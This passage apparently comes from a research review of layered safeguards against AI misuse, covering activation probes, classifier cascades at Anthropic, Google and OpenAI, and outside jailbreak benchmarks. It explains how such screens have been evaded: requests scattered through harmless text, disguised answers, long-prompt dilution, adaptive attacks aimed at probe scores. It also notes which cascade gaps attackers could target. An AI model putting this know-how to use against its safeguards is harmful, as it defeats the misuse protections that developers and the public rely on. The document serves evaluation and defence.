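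Combining layers can also weaken a clear signal. In one backdoor test on the largest model, the best single layer separated triggered from clean inputs almost perfectly (AUROC 0.989). Yet the combined score failed to flag 10% of triggered inputs, which Min and colleagues attribute to averaging that layer with the rest. A designer could instead raise an alarm whenever any single layer looks very unusual, but with 48 layers, every input would have 48 chances of causing a false alarm.

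The layers are also not independent checks, because each one works on the output of the layer before it. A prompt that the model processes like a harmless request in the early layers may well look harmless in later ones. The number of layers is therefore a poor guide to how much harder evasion has become.

### Differences between the tests

The three papers gave their attackers different powers and measured success in different ways, so the recall figures do not rank the detectors.

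| Detector | What the attacker controls | Use made of the detector | False-positive rate at the threshold | Did the attack still work? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local-sparsity screen (Chen and colleagues) | The prompt | None | Not stated | Yes, on 49 and 47 of 50 requests | No flags on either model |
| Four earlier detectors, tested by MTK's developers | The prompt | Attack aimed directly at the score | Set to 5% | Yes, in 57% to 92% of cases | Recall of 0% to 28% |
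| MTK | The prompt | Attack aimed at substitutes for the score | Set to 5% | Yes, in 72% and 88% of cases | Recall of 76% and 85% |
| LCF (Min and colleagues) | The model's training | Attack aimed directly at the score | Set to 10%, higher in practice | Varied with the backdoor and the pressure | 0% to 76.5% of triggered inputs got past |

The threshold alone has a large effect on recall. LCF's false-positive rate was two to three times MTK's, and accepting that many more false positives would raise the recall of almost any detector. The attackers' budgets are harder to compare. The MTK tests allowed 1,000 rounds of optimisation at each setting, but a persistent attacker with a copy of the system could run many more or try other methods.

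MTK's developers included the attack that defeated the local-sparsity screen among the ten in their ordinary comparison of detectors, without adapting it to any of them. MTK's AUROC against it was 0.938 on LLaMA3-8B and between 0.835 and 0.961 on three other models. HiddenDetect, HSF and GradSafe all scored below 0.1 on LLaMA3-8B, so they usually rated the attacks as more normal than harmless prompts. Reading every layer may have helped MTK, but SaP reads only one and reached 0.874. An AUROC does not show how many of these attacks MTK would flag at a given threshold, so it cannot be compared directly with the local-sparsity screen's 50 misses. Min and colleagues did not test LCF against this attack.

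All the attackers who adapted to a detector could also inspect the internals of both the model and the detector. Someone attacking a hosted chatbot usually sees only its replies and refusals, and so has much less information to optimise against. The adaptive tests used open models with at most eight billion parameters, far smaller than the models behind the leading commercial services.

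## What developers measure in production cascades

Unlike the researchers who ran those laboratory tests, developers of commercial chatbots can measure their safeguards on live traffic and pay people to attack the finished system from outside. Anthropic has published results from both for Constitutional Classifiers++, which Cunningham and colleagues described in January 2026. It is meant to stop users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

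### The system it replaced

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) guarded Claude with two fine-tuned language models. One read the prompt. The other read the reply as Claude wrote it, and cut it off once the estimated chance that the full reply would be harmful passed a threshold. Both learned from labelled examples that a language model generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

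The researchers invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works on the vast majority of forbidden questions in a field. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten test questions that were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. One apparent success exploited a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier flagged a reply.

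That early version refused far more requests than later ones. A more practical version raised the refusal rate on live traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. The researchers tested this version with automated attacks, and the guarded model refused over 95% of them. The 3,000 hours of testing and the 0.38-point increase therefore describe different systems, and quoting them together would wrongly imply that the practical version went through that testing. Anthropic later wrote that a bug bounty on the first generation had found one universal jailbreak.

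In further tests, Cunningham and colleagues found two general weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless material so that the prompt classifier did not recognise it, or get Claude to disguise its answer so that it looked innocent to a classifier that had not seen the prompt. Both are mimicry, and both worked because each classifier saw only half of the conversation. Two such attacks also lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test from 74% to 49% and 32%. This did little to reassure Cunningham and colleagues, because the large difference between the two scores suggested that attackers could find disguises that reduced performance even less.

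The developers first replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier" that reads the prompt and reply together. It was harder to fool but needed 50% more computation. To reduce the computation, they put a smaller language model in front of it as a screen, and later replaced that screen with a probe.

### The path of an exchange

While Claude writes a reply, the probe computes a weighted sum of the model's activations at each token. The result is a score *z*, which corresponds to a harm probability of 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), so a score of 0 means 50% and a score of −4 means about 2%. The system keeps a running average of the scores so that a single odd token doesn't raise an alarm, and this requires storing only one number between tokens.

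If the average stays below a threshold, the user receives the reply and no other classifier examines the exchange. If it rises above the threshold, the system sends the exchange to a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model that Anthropic fine-tuned as a classifier. The system then bases its decision on a combination of both scores:

*z*(final) = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on exchanges that a larger classifier had labelled harmful or harmless, so it is strictly a signature classifier, not an anomaly screen. The arrangement is still a serial cascade, because the Haiku classifier receives only the exchanges that the probe escalates. It therefore misses any harmful exchange that the probe lets through, even one it would easily have recognised.

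### The first threshold

Cunningham and colleagues' earlier cascade used a small language model as the screen. They set its threshold low enough to flag "the vast majority" of attacks in Anthropic's own red-teaming collections, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. In the final system, the probe escalated about 5.5% of live traffic. They do not give the probe's threshold or explain how they chose it.

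The rule for the earlier cascade set the recall first and accepted whatever share of traffic had to be escalated to reach it. This suits a first stage whose misses no later stage can catch. But the rule guarantees high recall only on attacks like those in the collections, which people designed to defeat other safeguards.

The best public evidence on the probe's own recall comes from about 7,000 exchanges by red-teamers whose work Anthropic had not used for training. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, attacks succeeded about 1.4% of the time against a probe that read every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, and more often against probes that read fewer layers. The all-layer probe did better than the small language model from the earlier cascade and almost as well as the Haiku classifier, although it flagged more harmless scientific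 requests.

A threshold that escalates 5.5% of traffic is probably much looser than one that flags 0.1%, so the probe should miss fewer of these attacks when it serves as a screen. However, the exchanges were a fixed collection, and nobody had written them to get past this probe.

### Cost and refusals

Cunningham and colleagues compare four generations of the system in a table. The first row is their own reimplementation of the 2025 design, and the table shows how much compute each system uses relative to it.

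| System | Relative computing cost | Live traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts by red-teamers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small language model, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then combined scores | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

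The cascade accounts for only part of the fall in compute from 150 to 27.8. An updated classifier and a more efficient pipeline would have cut compute to about a third on their own, and the cascade reduced it further by a factor of a little under two. The cascade's screen used 77% of its compute because it was a language model about a third the size of the second stage and had to read everything.

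The probe removed most of that cost because it reuses activations that Claude has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe reading every layer of an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. Nearly all of the remaining cost comes from the second stage, so it rises with the share of traffic escalated. Anthropic puts the total at roughly 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4. By proportion, sending every exchange to the second stage would bring that to about 18%, so the saving is large, but examining everything would not be unthinkably expensive.

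The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a shadow deployment, in which a system scores live traffic without affecting what users receive. The deployment covered Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. Out of a million exchanges, the probe would escalate about 55,000 and the complete system would refuse about 500, so the second stage would clear about 99% of the exchanges it receives.

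The paper defines 0.05% as the share of all queries the final system refused. Anthropic describes it as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but some of the refused queries may have been real attacks, so it is better read as a ceiling on wrongful refusals. Anthropic also reports an 87% drop from the original system, measured from the 0.38% published in 2025. Measured from the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about a third, and the final system refused more traffic than either of the two systems just before it. Different periods of traffic may explain some of these differences.

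None of this measures recall. The rate would be 500 refusals per million whether those refusals included 100 attacks or none. The low rate does show that the safeguard rarely blocks ordinary users, which gives Anthropic room to lower its thresholds if it finds that attacks are getting through.

### What paid attackers found

Cunningham and colleagues relied on a bounty programme to learn about missed attacks. Participants tried to find one approach that would get Claude to answer eight forbidden questions in detail. Language models graded the answers against a list of points taken from an unguarded model's replies. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got Claude to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half of the unguarded model's score. The largest reward was $35,000, with extra money for more detailed answers.

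Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system, in about 198,000 attempts. That is nearly two attempts a minute, which suggests that they automated much of the work. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no attack that got the system to answer all eight questions at the required level.

The published rate of 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand attempts is the lowest of the four systems, but it is very uncertain because it is based on a single vulnerability. At the previous cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and would produce one or none nearly half the time by chance. Even at the first system's rate, they would produce one or none about 12% of the time. These calculations treat attempts as independent, but a tester may spend thousands of them refining one idea, so the real uncertainty is greater. Anthropic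 also changed the programme between rounds, replacing four of the eight questions, raising the rewards, and giving testers sample questions and grading lists. The classifiers guarded three different versions of Claude, although Cunningham and colleagues argue that the classifiers matter more than the model.

The definition of a vulnerability fits the threat of a novice who needs reliable answers to a long series of questions. It excludes an attack that gets perfect answers to only five questions, or one that extracts a single critical fact, even though one fact might be all that some experts need.

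Red-teaming provides evidence about attackers with skill, time and rewards similar to the testers'. It may provide little evidence about others, as the previous cascade shows. Testers in the bounty programme made 569,000 attempts on that cascade without finding a universal jailbreak. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues report this in a footnote, and it is probably the most useful fact in the paper for judging the result on the final system.

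The tests also measure the whole safeguard together with Claude's own refusals. Cunningham and colleagues do not report whether the one successful attack stayed below the probe's threshold or went to the second stage and passed there. Improving the second-stage Haiku classifier could fix the problem only if the attack reached that stage.

### Combining scores

A strict gate discards the first stage's score once an exchange reaches the second stage. An attacker then needs to fool only the second classifier, even if the first stage was almost certain that the exchange was harmful. Anthropic's formula keeps the probe's score in the decision. The invented scores below show the effect. An exchange is escalated if its probe score is above −4 and refused if its combined score is above 0.

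| Exchange | Probe | Classifier | Decision by the classifier alone | Combined score | What the cascade does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack that fools the classifier | 3 | −2 | Release | 0.75 | Refuses |
| Harmless question on an alarming topic | 1 | −4 | Release | −1.25 | Releases |
| Attack that mostly fools the probe | −3 | 2 | Refuse | −0.75 | Releases |
| Attack that fully fools the probe | −5 | 8 | Refuse | 0.85 | Releases without calculating the combined score |

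Combining two detectors helps most when they make different mistakes. On the red-teaming exchanges, the probe and the Haiku classifier ranked attacks less similarly than two separate language models did. Averaging the probe with the Haiku classifier also stopped more attacks than averaging the two language models, and used less compute. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights using the same exchanges they scored the combinations on, which slightly inflates every combination's results. But equal weights worked almost as well, so the result probably does not depend on that choice.

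In the same data, a cascade with combined scores stopped more attacks than the Haiku classifier did when it examined everything alone, and used about a hundredth of the computation. This is consistent with the formula for a serial cascade, which multiplies the first layer's recall by the recall of whatever decides the escalated cases. Each layer can only lower the product, but combining scores can raise the second recall above what the classifier achieves alone. If the probe also escalates nearly every attack, the cascade's overall recall can exceed the classifier's.

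The third row shows how averaging the scores can miss an attack. If an exchange is barely escalated, with a probe score of −4, the system refuses it only if the classifier score is above about 4.9. The designer could avoid this by refusing whenever either score is very high, but that would cause more false alarms.

In the last row, the combined score would have been high enough for a refusal, but the classifier never ran, so no choice of weights would help. An attacker who knows this has good reason to focus on the probe. Anthropic argues that the probe is hard to fool because internal activations are much harder to manipulate than a model's final output. The laboratory results support this only partly. Attackers defeated several detectors that read activations, but they had full access to open models, whereas a user of Claude sees only replies and refusals.

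### Google's probe for cyberattacks

Google has also put probes into live versions of its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments behind them, which tried to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is difficult because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers, and both write prompts that look like ordinary programming.

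Kramár and colleagues' cascade has two thresholds. A prompt passes if its probe score is below the lower one and counts as an attack if its score is above the upper one. A language model decides the cases in between, and its verdict replaces the probe's score. The best setting sent about 8% of prompts to the language model. *Exstill*'s 8% figure for Google appears to come from this experiment. If so, it does not measure live traffic. Kramár and colleagues' main results do not include an escalation or refusal rate for deployed Gemini.

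Google chose thresholds by minimising a weighted average of error rates, in which one percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic counted as much as ten points of missed attacks. This is defensible because attacks are rare and false alarms affect a great many people, but it puts avoiding false alarms first, whereas Anthropic's rule is to first make sure that the screen catches nearly all known attacks. Google's weighting would suit a detector that blocks prompts by itself, but it is harder to justify for the lower threshold of a cascade, where a false alarm only triggers a second check.

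Sending the language model more than the best share of prompts increased the weighted error, because the model then overrode some of the probe's correct classifications. This is some evidence for using a cascade rather than sending every prompt to the model. However, the error bars were wide, and the best share might differ under a measure that gave more weight to missed attacks.

The probe's miss rate depended heavily on the kind of attack. Used alone at a single threshold, the probe chosen for most of the experiments missed 2% of known jailbreaks, 9% of short, plain requests, and 26% of attacks that developed gradually over a conversation. It did worst on attacks that another language model had reworded to fit naturally into an innocent-looking text, missing 42% of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, missed 21% of these attacks.

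The reworded set is Google's closest test of mimicry, but it was a mild test. Most of the rewording used no feedback from the detector, because a more elaborate method that used feedback did not work significantly better. In a cascade, a lower threshold would send some of the 42% to the language model, which would catch some of them. Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

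A first stage can also fail when attackers have not adapted to it. A simple probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks placed in very long prompts, because a short harmful passage hardly changes an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. Taking the highest score from any window of ten tokens reduced the misses to 3%. In a cascade that used the averaging probe as its first stage, the language model would have received almost none of these attacks, and a developer who tested only with short prompts would not have noticed the failure.

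### OpenAI's screen by topic

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the first model that the company rates as having critical cyberattack capability. As in the arrangement already described, the model's misuse monitor first runs a fast topic screen on every conversation. Several classifiers, some of which read activations, look for biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If any classifier flags a conversation, a reasoning model reviews it and blocks high-risk responses. For some high-risk uses, additional activation classifiers can pause a reply partway through while the system checks it.

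Classifiers can screen for topics more easily than for harm. A message about a virus should go to the second stage whether the sender is a student or a poisoner, so an attacker has to hide the subject rather than just sound innocent. This should make evasion harder, though some of the disguises that worked against Anthropic's first system did hide the subject. Using several classifiers also helps, because an attack has to get past all of them. The drawback is that many harmless messages from biologists and programmers need a second check. OpenAI does not report the share of traffic that the first stage escalates or the refusal rate on live traffic.

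OpenAI evaluates the two stages together, which avoids the mistake of multiplying their separate recall figures. Its test set mixes borderline cases from live traffic, conversations supplied by its investigators, and synthetic examples. If OpenAI found the live cases through its own monitors, the test set would contain too few of the attacks those monitors miss. The investigators may have found their cases in other ways, such as through a victim's report, and those cases could reveal attacks that the first stage let through.

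OpenAI also ran automated attacks on the model together with its safeguards. One part of this testing used about 200,000 hours of computing on high-end chips. Unlike ordinary users, the attackers could read the model's reasoning and the safeguards' internal policies. They found new jailbreaks that got the model to help exploit software flaws, and OpenAI added further protections in response. Outside organisations also ran tests, which belong with the independent evidence.

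### Accounts instead of messages

For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI says it worries less about a single response that gets past one layer, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help over many steps. The strength of this argument depends on whether each request has an independent chance of being caught. Suppose a project needs 20 harmful answers and the safeguards catch one disguised request in ten. If the chances are independent, the attacker gets all 20 answers unnoticed only about 12% of the time. If the attacker has one disguise that reliably works, they can reuse it for all 20 requests.

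When an account reaches a set risk level in its monitoring systems, OpenAI may review it more closely, sometimes with human reviewers, and can restrict or ban it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the monitors examine a wider context for high-risk users, and that the model refuses a broader range of their requests. These measures make clumsy attempts riskier for the attacker, because one flagged message can lead OpenAI to look more closely at messages that would otherwise have passed. They help much less against someone whose messages never trigger a monitor, since that account may never look risky enough to review.

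GPT-6 Astra has another monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions when the model uses tools. It checks for an agent exceeding the user's instructions, for example by deleting files without permission. An agent can follow a harmful instruction without exceeding it, so this monitor is not a second check for misuse.

### Safeguards on newer Claude models

NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products, says the cyber safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 use the same basic arrangement, with a probe on all traffic and a language-model classifier for the conversations the probe flags. Anthropic has therefore extended the design from weapons to cyberattacks, where harmless and harmful requests are harder to tell apart.

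Claude Fable 5 responds to alarms differently. When its cyber classifiers flag a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, according to Anthropic's system card, *Claude Fable 5*. A wrongly flagged user still gets an answer, though from a less capable model, so the developer can accept more false alarms. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests because the classifiers detect this kind of work effectively. This is good evidence of the classifiers' recall on undisguised tasks, but not on the disguised tasks an attacker would submit.

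Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on that model's system card, reports that the rate at which safety classifiers triggered on one benchmark fell from 42% to 5%. This figure also calls for caution, because it could reflect fewer false alarms, more missed attacks or some of each. Mowshowitz notes that measures of resistance to attack changed little, which favours fewer false alarms. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) makes the narrower claim that its filter refuses almost all direct requests for restricted chemical and biological knowledge, meaning requests that make no attempt to look normal.

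### What the developers disclose

The published accounts differ most in their figures for live traffic.

| | Anthropic, Constitutional Classifiers++ | Google, probes for Gemini | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the first stage looks for | Signs of harm in activations | Signs of harm in activations | Sensitive topics, in text and activations |
| Share sent to the second stage | About 5.5% of live traffic | About 8% in experiments | Not disclosed |
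| Refusals on live traffic | 0.05% | No figure in the main results | Not disclosed |
| How the second stage decides | Weighted average of both scores | The language model's verdict | The reasoning model's verdict |
| Review of unescalated traffic | None reported | General monitoring after launch | Review of risky accounts; no sampling of unescalated messages described |

Google's entry in the last row comes from its *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026), which describes how automated systems and human reviewers continuously monitor for misuse. The reviewers could be reading conversations that no detector flagged, but the description is too general to tell.

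A developer may check unescalated traffic without saying so publicly, and has some reason not to, since details could help attackers. OpenAI says it withholds material in its internal safeguards report for that reason. But publishing the number of attacks found in a random sample would reveal much less than publishing a threshold, and outsiders need some figure of that kind to estimate a screen's recall on live traffic. Anthropic could conveniently have collected one during its month of shadow deployment, when no user was waiting for the second stage's result. Cunningham and colleagues report that the probe escalated 5.5% of traffic that month, but not how the Haiku classifier would have classified any of the rest.

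## Outside tests of deployed safeguards

Outsiders can send harmful requests to the finished product and see what comes back, but they cannot sample the traffic that a developer's screen releases. They choose their own attacks and questions, and can try the same ones on several companies' models. They usually see only an answer or a refusal, so they learn little about what happened inside the safeguard.

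### The AI Security Leaderboard

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit that also tests models for developers before release, published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of four companies. The researchers sent the same attacks to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 through each company's public programming interface (API), so the attacks had to get past the model's own training and any safeguards around it.

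The attacks combined 67 techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. A program assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500. Nobody changed an attack after seeing how a model responded. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, explains in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the team left out adaptive attacks because it wanted a test that any deployed model ought to pass.

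The test used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. To save money, the team tested in three rounds. An attack first had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 requests in a domain, then on at least 12 of 24 others. An attack that passed both rounds was then tried on all 72 requests in the domain and counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75%. This procedure is itself a serial cascade with a lenient first stage. An attack with a true success rate of 75% has about a 97% chance of passing the first round.

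Automated graders counted a reply as a success only if it complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the harmful details on a prepared list. When people checked 600 replies, they found that the graders had counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. The counts for the weaker models are therefore probably too low. The zero counts for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are less doubtful, because the check included 200 randomly chosen replies from these two models and found no successful attacks among them.

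| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The team also found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which it had tested two weeks earlier. It ran the first round on Fable 5 and Sol at a medium reasoning setting. Models are generally easier to jailbreak when they reason less, so this setting did not make Fable 5 and Sol look more resistant.

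An attack counted in the table if it reached 75% in at least one domain. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes a $58 attack on Grok 4.5 that "pulled harmful information across every domain we tested". The technical report supports a narrower claim, since it lists universal jailbreaks for both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in four of the five domains but none in biology.

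### What the cost figures measure

The $58 and $278 figures are simple averages, which divide the API fees for the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. But a real attacker may need only one, and has to test it enough to know that it is reliable. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate what such an attacker would spend, which is roughly

cost ≈ price per attempt × attacks tried before one works × attempts per attack

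This attacker tries each attack on 8 requests and tests the promising ones on about 100. The estimate also adjusts for near-duplicates, because ten versions of one idea give an attacker fewer separate chances than ten different ideas, so a first success takes longer to find.

The price of a jailbreak depends heavily on how it is estimated. For cyberattacks on Grok 4.5, the average in the launch post is $24, but the estimate for a single reliable jailbreak is $206, or $954 if the attacker skips the quick first check. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the corresponding estimates with the quick check range from $307 to $581 in the four domains where it was jailbroken, so the headline "under $300" holds only for the simple average. The models ranked in the same order under every setting the team tried.

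All these figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. They include only API fees, not the cost of replacing accounts that a company closes after repeated alarms.

### No successes in 1,500 attacks

For Fable 5 and Sol, Timm and colleagues give a lower bound of about $14,200, based on a standard calculation for searches that find nothing. If a share *p* of all possible combinations were universal jailbreaks, the chance that 1,000 random ones would include none would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, so the random search rules out higher shares with 95% confidence. But the techniques can form more than 100 million combinations, so finding nothing is still compatible with about 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

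The $14,200 is also a lower bound on average spending, although the report describes it as the least an attacker would have to spend. If the average were exactly $14,200, about one attacker in ten would succeed within the first $1,500. Timm and colleagues give the same bound wherever they found nothing, including for Grok 4.5 in biology, so it doesn't show whether Fable 5 or Sol is harder to break.

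More importantly, the bound applies to an attacker who picks combinations at random. On Grok 4.5, 6% of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of those the red-teamer chose. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 2% and 46%. The red-teamer had not tailored the attacks to any of the models and could not revise them during the test. An adaptive attacker can do both and also use methods outside FAR.AI's collection.

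In a 2025 study by FAR.AI and the UK's AI Security Institute, a standard attack on an open layered pipeline never succeeded, but an attack designed for the pipeline's layers succeeded 71% of the time. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Both results show why surviving a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that a system can withstand an attacker who keeps adjusting, though neither shows that Fable 5 or Sol would have failed.

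### Measuring effort instead

A tester can work until an attack succeeds and report how long it took, rather than setting a fixed budget. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body, published results of this kind in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. The report compared two models released six months apart and found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak them for certain kinds of malicious request. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours and adds that every system tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass.

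These figures cover a different attacker from FAR.AI's. The institute's experts could learn from each failure, so several hours of their work is better evidence of resistance to adaptive attacks than any number of fixed prompts. The result also depends on who the experts are and how they work, so it is harder for others to repeat. The models in the report predate Fable 5 and Sol, so "every system" does not include those two.

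In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk at FAR.AI, the institute's Xander Davies attributed the improvement to targeted investment rather than to more capable models. His examples include extra robustness training and separate classifiers meant to flag harmful exchanges. On one model, breaking the safeguards for a narrow category of biological requests took about five hours, while other harmful categories took much less time. One would expect this pattern if the developer had built its classifiers for that category. A single figure for how hard a model is to break can therefore hide subjects where the safeguards provide little protection.

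### What a price can tell a defender

A rough cost estimate can still be useful. Almost anyone could afford $58, or even ten times that if the estimate were too low. The estimates also let a buyer or regulator compare systems under the same conditions. FAR.AI's random and expert-chosen attacks tended to succeed against the same combinations of model and domain, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations for Grok and Gemini. A cheap random search was therefore a good guide to where those two models were weak, but it didn't reliably predict how often an expert would succeed.

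Someone whom Fable 5 refuses can try Grok 4.5, so for harms that either model could assist with, the attacker's cost depends largely on whichever is cheaper to jailbreak. A jailbreak that was expensive to find may not stay expensive, because whoever finds it can share it, and the next user pays only for the answers. A high search cost therefore gives lasting protection only if the developer learns of successful attacks and fixes the weakness quickly.

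### FAR.AI's minimum standard

Along with the leaderboard, FAR.AI published version 1.0 of its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. It requires developers to deploy reasonable, up-to-date safeguards so that no known or easily found attack from the collection can reliably get usable help with the five kinds of threat. Timm and colleagues argue that this is fair because some companies' defences already meet it. A system that fails can be broken with techniques other developers have learned to stop, but a pass is much less informative because the standard omits adaptive attacks and many kinds of harm.

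The standard specifies the required result and lets developers choose the design. Timm and colleagues recommend monitoring the model's reasoning and activations, filtering inputs and outputs independently, training models to put the developer's instructions above the user's, and testing attacks in combination. A company could meet the standard with a serial cascade that never re-examines unflagged inputs, if its screen flags enough of the attacks in the standard's collection. Because that collection is fixed, a developer could also pass by training a signature classifier on similar attacks, without making its system much harder for an adaptive attacker to break. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks change, which would limit this problem.

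Anthropic said that the results reflected sustained investment in its safeguards. Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, objected to treating them as a comprehensive assessment of Gemini because some jailbreaks are more serious than others. His objection is reasonable because Timm and colleagues did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate or how much they would help an attacker, but it does not explain why two competitors had no universal jailbreaks under the same test.

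Disputes over severity are common. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that developers listen to FAR.AI's findings but contest their seriousness, set their own timetables for fixes and do not guarantee that they will act.

### A common scale for severity

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, released the Jailbreak Rating Framework, a draft method for settling such questions. The forum's members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the method concerns cybersecurity safeguards, according to Kumari's *Explained*. An assessor scores each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on each of four components, which Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains as follows.

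| Component | Part of the rating | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Severity | Nothing beyond what existing tools or models offer | Capabilities similar to the model's without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Severity | Works for one specific action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | Likelihood | Needs steering by someone with a high degree of knowledge | A novice can use it with little effort |
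| Ease of discovery | Likelihood | Needs heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The assessor combines the severity and likelihood scores into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how much the other scores can change the rating. A jailbreak that anyone can find and use therefore gets a low rating if it only provides help already available elsewhere. Publicly available tools keep improving, so the same score may mean something different in 2028. Anthropic had published an early draft of its own severity framework when it redeployed Fable 5, and Tom's Hardware found the Forum's framework strikingly similar to it. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on version 1.0 before then.

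The framework would make some of FAR.AI's findings easier to interpret. A cyber jailbreak that costs a few dozen dollars and uses public techniques would presumably score high for ease of discovery, but its overall rating would also depend on capability gain, which FAR.AI did not measure. The framework helps less in judging a screen, because none of its four components covers whether the attack set off an alarm. Two jailbreaks could have the same rating even if the screen flags only one of them and the second layer wrongly clears it. The operator could then search past alarms for earlier uses of the flagged jailbreak, but not of the other, which set off no alarms.

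### Refusals, false alarms and repeated attempts

FAR.AI sent only harmful requests, so a system that refused every chemistry question would have scored perfectly on FAR.AI's chemical tests. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced its Safety Index on 1 December in *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index counts refusals of harmless requests against a model. It combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of related harmless requests it answers, and gives the first share more weight. Four of its five evaluations adapt public tests. Artificial Analysis developed the fifth to see whether models still refuse when attacked with common adversarial techniques, and plans to add more sophisticated techniques later.

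The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, which avoids arguments about what a model should refuse. Artificial Analysis tested closed models through their developers' own services but ran open models locally without safety classifiers, as a motivated attacker could after downloading them. A gap between a closed and an open model could therefore come from the models' training, the closed model's safeguards, or both.

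Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests models privately for AI developers, launched a public tracker on the same day. It says it pays for the public tests itself and controls what it publishes. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. Attackers compromised it within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time, while one open Nvidia model failed 94.3% of the time. Google's earlier model had done poorly on FAR.AI's test, but that test covered a different model and a different threat, so neither ranking can replace the other.

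The 2.3% success rate depends on the limit of 15 attacks. If every further set of 15 had the same independent chance of success, at least one of 150 attacks would succeed about 21% of the time. The true figure could be lower if some cases resist every attack, or higher if the attacker learns from failures. According to iAfrica, the tracker also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

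### Which layer let the attack through

These tests differ in how closely their attackers resemble an adaptive one, and none of the published results isolates a screen.

| Test | Did the tester adapt to the defence? | Does the published result identify the layer that failed? |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI's leaderboard | No, the team fixed its attacks beforehand | No, it scores the whole system |
| AI Security Institute's expert tests | Yes, experts searched until they found a jailbreak | No, the effort figures cover the whole system |
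| Artificial Analysis' Safety Index | It uses common techniques | Partly, since it distinguishes API refusals from the model's own |
| Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark | It allows up to 15 attacks | No, the rates cover the whole system |

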